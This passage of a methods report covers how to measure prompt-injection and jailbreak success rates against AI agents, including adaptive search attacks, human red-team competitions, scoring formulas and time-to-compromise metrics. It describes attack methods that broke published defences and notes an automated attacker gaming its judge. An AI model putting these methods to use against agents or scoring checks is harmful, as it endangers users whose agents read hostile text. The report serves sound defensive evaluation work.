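The measured success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 would have been 3% with GPT-5.4 as the attacker and 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. The choice of attacker also affects comparisons between defenders. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro look equally safe when GPT-5.4 attacks them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro looks far worse when it attacks itself. An attacking model may do badly because it lacks skill or because its safety training makes it refuse to write attacks, and neither is evidence that the defender is safe.

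Using several attackers reduces this problem. Together, the three models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful attack texts as the best of them did alone, but they used three times as many contests.

### Fixed suites and how they multiply

A fixed suite is a set of attacks that testers write in advance and run unchanged on every agent. Suites often look larger than they are, because testers usually write a small number of templates (attack texts with gaps to fill in) and combine them with other parts of the test. StakeBench grows like this:

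22 templates × 12 product categories = 264 cases

264 cases × 3 repeats × 4 agents = 3,168 runs

The runs use only 22 templates. Nine rewrite the user's request, and the other 13 plant text in the store. The published success rates for planted text therefore come from 468 runs per agent but only 13 different attacks. If all four agents have learned to ignore the phrasing of one template, the attack will fail in all 144 runs that use it. Runs that share a template give less information than the same number of independent runs.

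TRAP, the benchmark by Korgul and colleagues, also builds its attacks by combining components. It pairs each of seven principles of persuasion from psychology with each of five known methods of manipulating language models to make 35 templates. Applying these to 18 user tasks gives 630 attacks, and running each once on six models gives 3,780 runs. Attack success rates ranged from 13% on GPT-5 to 43% on DeepSeek-R1.

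Pairing every attack template with every task helps show what makes an attack work, because testers can compare templates on the same tasks. But they can't separate the effects of two features that always change together. In TRAP's main results, 735 of the 948 successes came from buttons and 213 from links, but each task had either buttons or links, so the button tasks may have been easier to attack for other reasons.

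Korgul and colleagues settled this with a separate test. They gave three models the same email task and the same 35 attack texts, once with a button and once with a link. The success rates were 46% for buttons and 6% for links with GPT-OSS-120B, 66% and 9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 46% and 6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They write that small changes to the interface or context often doubled the success rate, but here using a button instead of a link raised it about sevenfold. Two testers using the same agent, task and wording could therefore report 6% or 46%, depending on whether they chose a link or a button.

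### Ad hoc variants

Most attack suites contain some ad hoc variants, which are rewordings that testers choose without any rule, often after seeing which attacks work. Rewording a failed attack is a sensible way to find a weakness, but it becomes a problem when the tester puts all the rewordings, or only the best ones, into a suite and calculates a success rate.

Near-duplicate attacks can distort the results. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the organisers removed repeated attacks only if they were identical, so an attack counted as new even if only a comma had changed. They later found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one participant, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Counting these as 63 discoveries overstates how many weaknesses people found. Near-duplicates can also lower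 a success rate if someone submits a hundred versions of an idea that never works.

Selection is a more serious problem because it nearly always pushes the measured rate up. If a tester writes 20 rewordings, each with a true success rate of 10%, and runs each one ten times, there is a 77% chance that at least one succeeds three or more times. A tester who keeps the best one will therefore usually report a rate of 30% or more for a wording whose true rate is 10%.

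Repeating a test on fresh runs exposes this. Jain and colleagues picked two scenarios in which one model had done much worse than the others, then ran new contests. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up a password in 9 of the 15 original contests (60%) and 30 of the 60 new ones (50%). Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a forged approval in 8 of the 15 original contests (53%) and 26 of the 60 new ones (43%). Chance could explain either drop, but extreme results tend to become less extreme when someone repeats the test. The weaknesses were still real, since the other models' rates in the new contests were 10% or lower.

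Jain and colleagues also replayed the attack texts from 62 winning contests, three times each, against the model they had beaten. Every attack had a 100% success rate when it was selected, but only 67% of the replays succeeded.

The last problem is that ad hoc variants aren't a representative sample of any larger set of attacks. Nobody has a list of all possible planted texts to sample from, or knows how often real attackers would use each one. If 25% of a tester's variants succeed, it is hard to say what wider set of texts would have the same success rate. Testers can instead define a narrower population, such as everything that a particular attack program produces with particular settings. A random sample of its output then supports a claim about that program, but not about attackers in general.

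### Adaptive search

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes planted texts, tries them on the agent to score them, selects the most promising, and uses the results to guide the next proposals. The attacker can be a person, a language model, or a program that makes many small changes and keeps those that help.

Nasr and colleagues used such loops to attack 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences. The rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95% for two defences that alter the prompt to emphasise the user's task, and from 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions. Their attacks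 succeeded 71% of the time against the most resistant of the four filters they tested.

These results show that the defences can fail, but they do not measure how hard it is to break them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. They warn that the figures do not support ranking the defences. The tests also used simulated tools and plain text instead of a real browser.

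Many of the original low rates came from the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. Those attacks are fixed texts, and Nasr and colleagues note that new defences quickly beat them. A low rate against them now shows only that an agent resists attacks that have been public for about two years. AgentDojo's simulated tasks are still useful, and the US government's testers and Nasr's team both wrote new attacks for them.

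In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) published its tests of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ready-made attacks succeeded 11% of the time, which suggested that the model was much safer than its predecessor. New attacks succeeded 81% of the time, showing that this improvement meant little against an attacker who had studied the model.

The testers measured the 81% success rate on a random set of office tasks that they had not used to develop the attacks. Otherwise, the rate might have reflected wording that suited a few particular tasks. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging environments. The 81% is the rate for the strongest new attack, so selecting the best result may have raised it slightly, but not enough to explain the 70-point gap.

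Adaptive attackers can also choose where to plant the text. MUZZLE, the program by Syros and colleagues, observes an agent doing the user's task, then ranks the places on the page that the agent reads and an attacker could edit. It plants text in the highest-ranked place and runs the agent again. MUZZLE revises the wording if the agent reads the text but ignores it, and moves the text elsewhere if the agent never reads it. The search ends when the attack works or no places are left to try.

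The 44 "distinct attacks" that Syros and colleagues report for MUZZLE are successful runs, many of them repeats against the same goal. They tested 20 combinations of agent, user task and attacker goal, and ran the search five times on each. Of these 100 searches, 44 succeeded completely, and MUZZLE succeeded at least once in 19 of the 20 combinations. "44% of searches" or "19 of 20 combinations" would be clearer.

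Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE with WASP's fixed templates, running both ten times on each of three websites. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 87% of runs and WASP's in 20%. The gap would probably be smaller on goals chosen without regard to earlier results, because they chose attacker goals that MUZZLE had already achieved and replayed attacks it had already found. The 44% from the original searches is a better guide to how often MUZZLE finds a working attack.

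Automated search can also find attacks that satisfy the scoring rule without beating the agent. The more attempts a search makes, the more chances it has to find a flaw in the judge. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had to make a model write a certain phrase, and it earned a high score by repeating the phrase many times in the planted text. This worked because language models tend to copy what they have just read, so the score was not evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

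### Human competitions and automated attackers

Companies and governments have also paid large groups of people to attack agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers a competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. A selection of the successful attacks also worked on models outside the competition, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

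Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search. They held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, then looked at a set of scenarios that both the participants and the search had attacked. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favored the participants, because one program competed against hundreds of people, any one of whom could win a scenario for the whole group. The search also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and a newer model might do better.

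The attacker is hard to specify in a competition because the organisers can set the rules but not how much effort participants make. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, participants could switch between models and scenarios at any time, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputation would not affect who attacked which model, and most models ended up with 130 to 160 different attackers. This makes the comparison between models fairer but does not ensure that each model faced equal effort.

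The participants also had more information than most real attackers. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound. This is reasonable given how much the participants knew, but it does not account for skill or persistence. The rates average beginners' and experts' attempts, and an expert working alone would succeed more often. The participants also had not run out of ideas, because successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts until the end.

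Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main competition and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. For someone deciding whether to let an agent read strangers' text, knowing that Claude Opus 4.5 was broken in 13 of 37 scenarios is probably more useful than knowing that 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded.

Automated attackers are easier to specify than human ones because testers can give a program the same information and number of attempts in every scenario, and rerun it later. People are better at finding kinds of attack that nobody has programmed, and CAISI considers competitions especially valuable for models that already resist the known ones. The two work well together if testers use people to discover new attacks and a program to measure how widely those attacks succeed.

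### What fixed suites are good for

Fixed suites are still useful despite their failures. They take little work, since nobody has to search for attacks, and other testers can repeat them exactly. When Korgul and colleagues ran a sample of 120 TRAP attacks three times, the success rates differed by less than three percentage points.

Fixed suites are also the best way to detect regressions, where an update makes an agent worse. Suppose a developer runs the same 500 attacks after every update, and the success rate goes from 2% to 9%. Since the attacks haven't changed, the agent has probably become weaker, and the developer can look up which attacks now get through. An adaptive attacker gives a less clear signal, because a higher success rate may only mean that the attacker's language model has improved since the last test.

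The same property makes fixed suites useful for testing one setting at a time. After the competition, the organisers ran 2,449 of the successful attacks on two versions of the model Kimi K2. The attacks worked 30% of the time on the version that reasons before it answers and 35% on the version that doesn't.

A high attack success rate on a fixed suite is good evidence that an agent is vulnerable, because anyone can use old, public attacks that still work. A low rate is much weaker evidence that the agent is secure, because the developer may have trained the model on those attacks, or the attacks may only ever have worked well against weaker models.

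A suite of attacks collected mostly from weak models will make a strong model look safe. Of the competition attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. TRAP, by Korgul and colleagues, found the same asymmetry. Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on the other models 83% of the time on average, compared with 39% for those that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1.

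Suites built from past successes also test new models less severely than old ones. The full set of 2,679 competition attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but the organisers selected some of the attacks because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none were developed against Gemini 3 Pro. A fair comparison would leave out the attacks obtained against the older model, or give attackers the same time on the newer one.

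### A procedure for choosing attacks

Testers who pick scenarios by hand can change the result substantially without noticing. In StakeBench, attacks that tried to make the agent buy a product from the category the user wanted succeeded in 71% of runs with one agent program and 79% with the other. When the attacker's product came from a different category, the rates were 31% and 28%. The following procedure limits testers' freedom to choose scenarios.

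1. Write the attacker's specification before writing any attacks. Include what the attacker cannot do, and say whether they can practise on a copy of the agent.

2. Choose scenarios by a rule. For example, list ten user tasks, six places where the attacker could plant text and five attacker goals, which gives 300 combinations. Remove the ones that are impossible on the site, then draw 60 at random from the rest. If some goals matter more than others, decide in advance how many scenarios each goal will get.

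3. Set aside some of the scenarios, say 40 of the 60, before development begins. Neither the people who write the attacks nor those who adjust the safeguards should see them. Keep close relatives together, because a held-out scenario that differs from a development scenario only in the product's name is hardly new.

4. Record every variant anyone tries, including the failures and the ones they give up on. Note which earlier attack each variant came from, so that readers can tell 60 separate ideas from one idea in 60 wordings. In a competition, this means keeping the drafts as well as the entries.

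5. State the stopping rule before the first attempt. Jain and colleagues stopped at the first success or after 15 attempts. A tester with no rule can stop early when the rate looks pleasingly low, or keep going until it looks alarming.

6. Use the held-out scenarios once, with fresh runs. To find out whether an attack works beyond the tasks it was written for, run the finished attack on them unchanged, as CAISI did. To find out what an attacker could achieve by studying each scenario, freeze the search program instead and let it run on each one with the same budget.

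If the testers revise their attacks after seeing the held-out results, those scenarios become development scenarios, and the testers need to draw new held-out scenarios before reporting a rate.

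## Turning repeated attempts into a success rate

Testers who attack each scenario several times can report a per-attempt rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed, or a per-scenario rate, which is the share of scenarios where at least one of k attempts succeeds. The per-scenario rate can only rise or stay the same as k increases, so it means little unless the tester states k.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

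The per-attempt rate has two versions, which differ when some scenarios receive more attempts than others. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, defines both. The pooled version divides all successes by all attempts. The scenario-weighted version averages the success rates of the individual scenarios. If one scenario has 45 successes in 90 attempts and another has none in 10, the pooled rate is 45% and the scenario-weighted rate is 25%.

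The pooled rate gives more weight to the scenarios that attackers tried more often, which matters in competitions where participants can move between scenarios. The scenario-weighted rate usually describes the agent better because it doesn't depend on which scenarios were popular.

Stopping at the first success distorts both the pooled rate and the scenario-weighted rate. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of success in half the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The true average is 25%. If testers stop work on a scenario after one success or ten failures, they make about two attempts on each vulnerable scenario and ten on each of the others, so the pooled rate is only about 8%. The scenario-weighted rate is about 35%, because a scenario where the first attempt succeeds counts as 100%. Testers can avoid both errors by using only the first attempt in each scenario or by always making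 all ten. Early stopping doesn't change the share of scenarios with at least one success in ten attempts, since later attempts cannot undo a success.

### The formula for equal, independent attempts

Suppose every attempt on a scenario has the same probability p of success, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The attacker succeeds at least once in every other case:

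chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that it reaches about 60% after 90 attempts, even though each attempt is no more effective than before.

The formula describes repeated attempts on a single scenario well. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked it on records of repeated attempts to jailbreak several chatbot models, covering 159 harmful requests. For each individual request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank with more attempts about as fast as the formula predicts.

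### Why the formula fails when scenarios differ

Testers make a mistake when they put the average rate for a whole suite into the formula. If p is 0% in half the scenarios and 40% in the other half, the average is 20%, but no scenario has a 20% chance of success.

| Attempts per scenario (k) | Formula with p = 20% | Actual rate, half at 0% and half at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
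| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 50% |

By the tenth attempt the attacker has succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, and further attempts on the others fail. The formula assumes that every scenario is somewhat vulnerable, so it predicts that the rate will keep rising towards 100%.

If attempts within each scenario are independent and equally likely to succeed, differences between scenarios cannot raise the actual rate above the formula's prediction. Because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, its average across scenarios is at least as large as its value at the average p, so the average chance that all k attempts fail is at least as high as the formula gives.

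Requests in real suites seldom split neatly into two groups. In the jailbreak records that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, a small share of requests had very low success probabilities. Attackers soon succeeded on the easy requests, after which more attempts helped mainly on the hard ones. For most models, the average success rate therefore approached 100% roughly along a power law. Every tenfold increase in attempts divided the remaining gap by about the same factor. The rate rose faster against Llama 3 8B because attackers could succeed on every request within their budget.

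### Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) shows how far off the formula can be. Anthropic tested the model as an agent controlling a computer through its screen and attacked it with Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks over many attempts. These are the results with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason for longer.

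| | One attempt | 200 attempts | Formula's prediction for 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| With safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% | almost 100% |

If every attempt had a 9.7% chance of success, 200 independent attempts at a goal would all fail about once in 700 million cases. But with safeguards on, every attempt failed for 43% of the goals.

The rate at 200 is the share of attacker goals for which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded. Anthropic does not give the number of goals, but it was probably 14, because all 12 rates in the table at 200 attempts are multiples of one-fourteenth. For example, 78.6% is 11 out of 14, and 57.1% is 8 out of 14. The 12 rates cover three models with and without safeguards and extended thinking. A suite of 28 or 42 goals could also produce them, but only by an unlikely coincidence.

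The one-attempt rate of 17.8% must average several attempts per goal, because a single attempt at each of the 14 goals could produce 14.3% (2 of 14) or 21.4% (3 of 14), but nothing in between. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated this average. If the average includes attempts that Shade made after refining its attacks, 17.8% is not the chance that a first attempt works.

Assuming there were 14 goals, Shade failed in all 200 attempts at three of them when no safeguards were in place. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 200 independent attempts would all fail about 13% of the time, so the chance for those three goals was probably around 1% or lower. The 17.8% average doesn't show that Shade could achieve some goals easily and others hardly at all.

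The number of attempts also affects how useful the safeguards look and how models compare. The safeguards cut the one-attempt rate by 45%, but at 200 attempts they cut the number of goals achieved by only 27%, from 11 to 8. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 had a much lower one-attempt rate than Claude Opus 4.5 (17.8% against 28.0%), but both reached 78.6% after 200 attempts.

Anthropic's browser tests show the same pattern across 389 scenarios, a much larger set than the suite of 14 goals. Without safeguards, 6.4% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts success in 48% of scenarios after ten attempts, but the measured rate was 18.8%.

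Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because the computer-use test used a strong attacker and simplified scenarios in which Claude could always find the planted text. The figures are also out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports further gains in resistance to prompt injection, including in computer use.

### Estimating the curve from recorded attempts

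Testers who make many attempts per scenario can estimate the rate at every smaller k without running the agent again. For a scenario with n recorded attempts and c successes, the estimate is:

estimated rate at k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the share of all groups of k recorded attempts that contain at least one success. Averaging this share over the scenarios gives the per-scenario rate at k. *Cortex* notes that the estimate has no systematic error if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

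If two of ten attempts succeed, for example, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain no success, so the estimated success rate for five attempts is 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the earlier formula gives only 67%. That method tends to underestimate the rate because it treats an uncertain figure from ten attempts as the exact probability.

This calculation also removes the effect of the order of the attempts. In the invented results for five scenarios at the start of this report, counting attempts in the recorded order gives per-scenario rates of 20%, 20%, 40% and 60% after one, two, three and four attempts. Averaging over every possible order gives 20%, 37%, 50% and 60%.

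The method cannot estimate a rate for more attempts than the testers made. Going further requires an assumption about how success probabilities vary between scenarios. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They estimate both from the recorded successes, then project from the measured rate at n attempts to a larger number k:

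predicted rate at k = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n ÷ k)^α

If the rate is 80% at 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 92%. The tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of unbroken scenarios by a factor of 2.5, from 20% to 8%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests to chatbots, using 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The simpler method of putting each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k had an average error of 12 points, partly because it predicts a success rate of zero for any request with no successes in the first 100 attempts.

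The beta distribution has the opposite weakness. It assumes that every scenario has some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Some attacks on a browser agent may have no chance, for example because the browser blocks a necessary action. In a suite like the one with half its scenarios at p = 0, the prediction would eventually be far too high. Testers should therefore label projected rates and report them separately from measured ones.

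### Repeating, varying and adapting

A rate at k also depends on what the attacker does between attempts. An attacker can run the same planted text again, try a different text, or revise the text after seeing what happened. A success rate over 200 attempts measures something different in each case.

Repeating the same text measures how much the agent's behavior varies between runs. If the agent starts afresh each time and the page stays the same, the attempts are close to independent, and the formula works well for a single scenario. If the agent always behaves identically, repetition adds nothing. CAISI repeated the same text 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success for every attacker goal, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so here too success rates differed widely between goals, which the average doesn't show.

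Trying different texts also measures how varied the attacks are, since rewordings of one idea tend to fail together. Testers should also separate two rates. The first is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the texts works. The second is the share in which the single most successful text works. If ten texts each work in only one of ten scenarios, and each in a different one, the first rate is 100% and the second is 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both.

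With an attacker who adapts, the chance of success can change from one attempt to the next. The general formula is:

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Each p is the chance that an attempt succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. An adaptive attacker can raise these values by learning, so it may do better than its first attempt suggests. In the comparison by Jain's team, for example, the attacker won contests only when it could read its earlier attempts.

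Choosing groups from recorded attempts does not work for adaptive attacks. The 180th attempt may succeed only because of what the attacker learned from the previous 179, so that success could not have happened in a test of five attempts. *Cortex* treats a whole adaptive search as one trial with a fixed budget. Running one search of 200 attempts on each goal gives one result per goal, not 200 independent results. To find out how reliably the search succeeds, testers need to restart it several times.

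Even an adaptive attacker may succeed less often over repeated attempts than the simple formula predicts. This happened with Shade against Claude Opus 4.6, where differences between goals lowered the success rate more than any learning by Shade raised it.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They point out that nobody would evaluate a new medical treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. Comparing a success rate at one attempt with a rate at 200 has the same flaw, and running more tests would not fix it. Even when the number of attempts matches, the measurements can be invalid, for instance if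 the judge makes more mistakes on one agent than on another.

The examples come from jailbreaks of older chatbots, mainly Meta's Llama 2 models from 2023. The percentages don't indicate how vulnerable current browser agents are, but the reasoning applies to any test with repeated attempts.

One study compared a new jailbreak method with an established one on Llama 2 13B and reported success rates of 89% for the new method and 31% for the established one. For each request, the new method drew eight responses from the model under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. The established method got one response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success 98% of the time. Even a weak method could therefore reach a high rate with that many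 responses, so the study could not show that the new method was better.

To see how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses per request under each one. On Llama 2 13B, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under nearly all of them. The rate for at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others. This barely changed the average but gave more requests some chance of success, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

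Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a study of 17 jailbreak methods, which had allowed each method about 50 tries per request but sent the plain requests, with no jailbreak, only once. When they sent the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak method had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

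This shows that a method with 50 tries should be compared with a baseline that also gets 50 tries. It doesn't prove that asking repeatedly works as well as a jailbreak, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from the original study and an unusually high temperature of 2.0. The equivalent for a browser agent would be to run one simple planted text 200 times alongside an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts. If the two success rates are similar, the adaptive attacker's success came mostly from repetition.

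Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, sending 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none of their three judges found any successes. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% according to a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, and 50% according to a language model that scored the content. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

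Judge errors can account for part of such an increase, because a rate at k gives the judge k chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes and its errors are independent, 63% of completely secure scenarios would have at least one recorded success after 100 attempts.

The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Feng and colleagues compared an attack that makes random changes to a request with one that uses a model trained to write attacks. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the trained model did better with one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led by 93% to 75% at 1,000. The random changes eventually broke more requests, although the trained model succeeded more often on the ones it could break.

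Nguyen and colleagues found another reversal when they compared an attack that rewords a request with one that sets it in a fictional story. The rewording attack led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 responses and the story attack only one, but it trailed by 50 points when each could draw up to five. In the second comparison, the rewording attack could also run fewer separate searches, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole change.

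### Choosing k

Published tests use very different values of k. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts for computer use and 10 for browsing in the same system card, while The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites a Gray Swan test with 15. The value of k should depend on how many times the attacker in question could try.

| Attacker | Attempts to test | Rate to report |
|---|---|---|
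| Plants one text for one agent to read once | One run in each scenario | Per-attempt rate |
| Posts new reviews until the shop closes the account | Different texts, up to the number the shop would probably allow | Per-scenario rate at that number |
| Practises on a private copy of the agent | Hundreds of adaptive attempts, then fresh runs of the finished attack | Per-scenario rate for the search, and per-attempt rate for the finished attack |
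| Plants one text that many agents will read | Repeated runs of the same text | Per-attempt rate, to estimate the number of victims |

Measuring an attacker who practises in private requires two rates, one for finding an attack that works once and one for how reliably that attack works again. A per-scenario rate over 200 attempts counts a goal as achieved even if 199 attempts failed and the successful text would rarely work again. When Jain's team replayed winning attacks, only 67% of the replays succeeded. An attacker may get only one chance against a real user, and only fresh runs of the finished text can measure how likely it is to work on that occasion.

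When many agents will read the same text, the per-attempt rate is more useful than a per-scenario rate at a large k, because it gives the share of visiting agents that the attacker can expect to hijack. The per-scenario rate gives only the chance of hijacking at least one agent, which can be close to 100% with thousands of visitors, even for a weak attack.

### Publishing the curve

Testers should publish the success rate at many values of k, such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200, because readers will have different attackers in mind. Rates at only two values can hide large differences between them. Suppose three of 14 goals are impossible and each of the other 11 has a 22.7% chance of success per attempt. If attempts are independent, the rate is 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% at 200, the same as the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards. Both rates would also be the same if three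 goals were impossible, two succeeded every time, and nine had a 5.5% chance per attempt. But at ten attempts, the rate is 73% in the first case and 42% in the second.

For each scenario, testers should also publish the attacker's goal, the outcome of every attempt in order, and the rule for stopping. They should state whether the attacker repeated one text, tried several or adapted. Other people can then calculate either version of the per-attempt rate. Unless the attacker adapted, they can also calculate the per-scenario rate at any k up to the number of attempts. Summary figures are rarely detailed enough for these calculations. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logged data from earlier work was not detailed enough to reanalyse.

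Results for each scenario also show what the attacker achieved. The five goals behind CAISI's average of 57% ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program had a high success rate and could give the attacker access to the user's whole computer. Stealing files had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against dismissing it, because a single theft would do far more damage than many harmless emails.

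## Measuring time to compromise

Time to compromise is the effort spent before the first success. It distinguishes an attack that first succeeds on the second attempt from one that first succeeds on the 199th, whereas a per-scenario rate at 200 attempts counts both the same.

### From time to effort

Engineers describe a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring security in a similar way. Ratings at the time, such as the levels in the US Department of Defense's "Orange Book", graded how developers designed and built a system. A higher level probably meant better security, but nobody could use it to work out how well the system would resist attack.

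Time is a poor measure of security because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues replaced it with the attacker's effort, which combines money, working hours, skill and experience. Effort includes work that the target's owner never sees, such as practising on a different system. It also covers attacks that take almost no time, such as a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size.

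If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of a system is a function of effort:

R(e) = probability that E is greater than e

A system with R = 90% at 100 hours has a 90% chance of surviving 100 hours of attack. R falls as effort grows, but it may never reach zero, since some systems might survive unlimited effort.

Measuring effort proved difficult. In a pilot experiment reported in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993), 13 students attacked a network of 22 university workstations over seven weeks and reported what they did. Some students reported taking over a workstation and then the central server as one attack, and others reported it as two. One student's password-guessing program ran on 22 workstations for about 24 hours. That effort could be counted as one attack, 24 hours or 528 machine hours, though it probably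 took little of the student's own time.

*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers seldom succeed in the first phase, while they are learning about the system. They succeed much more often in the standard phase, then rarely again in the innovative phase, when they need new ideas. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour is the same however long the attackers have gone without one.

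Tests of agents can mix these phases or leave some out. A fixed suite of public attacks, for example, covers only the standard phase.

The name "time to compromise" appears in work on industrial control systems. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, defined it as the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of access to one component of a system. They estimated it from the attacker's skill and the number of known vulnerabilities, using three cases:

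- The attacker already has a working method, and needs one day on average.
- The attacker knows of a vulnerability but has to find or write a method, which takes 5.8 days for each vulnerability tried.
- The attacker has to wait for a new vulnerability, which takes 21 days on average for an expert and 193 for a novice.

The model weights each time by the probability of that case. For an expert attacking a component with 19 known vulnerabilities, the first case has a probability of about 60% and the second about 40%:

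0.60 × 1 day + 0.40 × 5.8 days = 2.9 days

After security improvements reduced the 19 vulnerabilities to 11, the estimated time to compromise rose to only 3.8 days. The improvements had removed 86% of the vulnerabilities in the whole system, so progress would have looked much greater if measured by a simple count.

McQueen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not validated these estimates and that they chose the one-day figure "somewhat arbitrarily". Testers of agents can measure time to compromise directly by recording attacks, but the result still depends heavily on the attacker. In this model, a novice needed 55.5 days to break into the component that took an expert 2.9 days.

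Ratings for safes specify the attacker's equipment as well as the time. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, rates a safe TL-15 if it withstands 15 minutes of attack with common hand tools and portable power tools. The clock counts only working time, so it stops while the testers rest or set up. A TRTL-30 safe withstands 30 minutes, and the testers may also use cutting torches. Each rating is a minimum, because a safe that passes might have lasted much longer. An equivalent rating for an agent would specify the attacking model, the information that model has and the number of attempts.

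### Units of effort

| Unit | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Runs of the agent against one version of an attack | A quick rewording and a week's research both count as one |
| Strategies | Separate plans of attack, each of which may take several tries | The size and quality of a plan depend on who writes it |
| Agent steps | Clicks, typing and other actions within a run | They measure the agent's work, not the attacker's |
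| Wall-clock time | Time from the start of the attack to the first success | It shrinks if the attacker runs several attempts at once |
| Expert hours | Working time of skilled people | Experts differ, and an automated attack may use almost none |
| Money | Wages, computing and payments for using models | Prices change |

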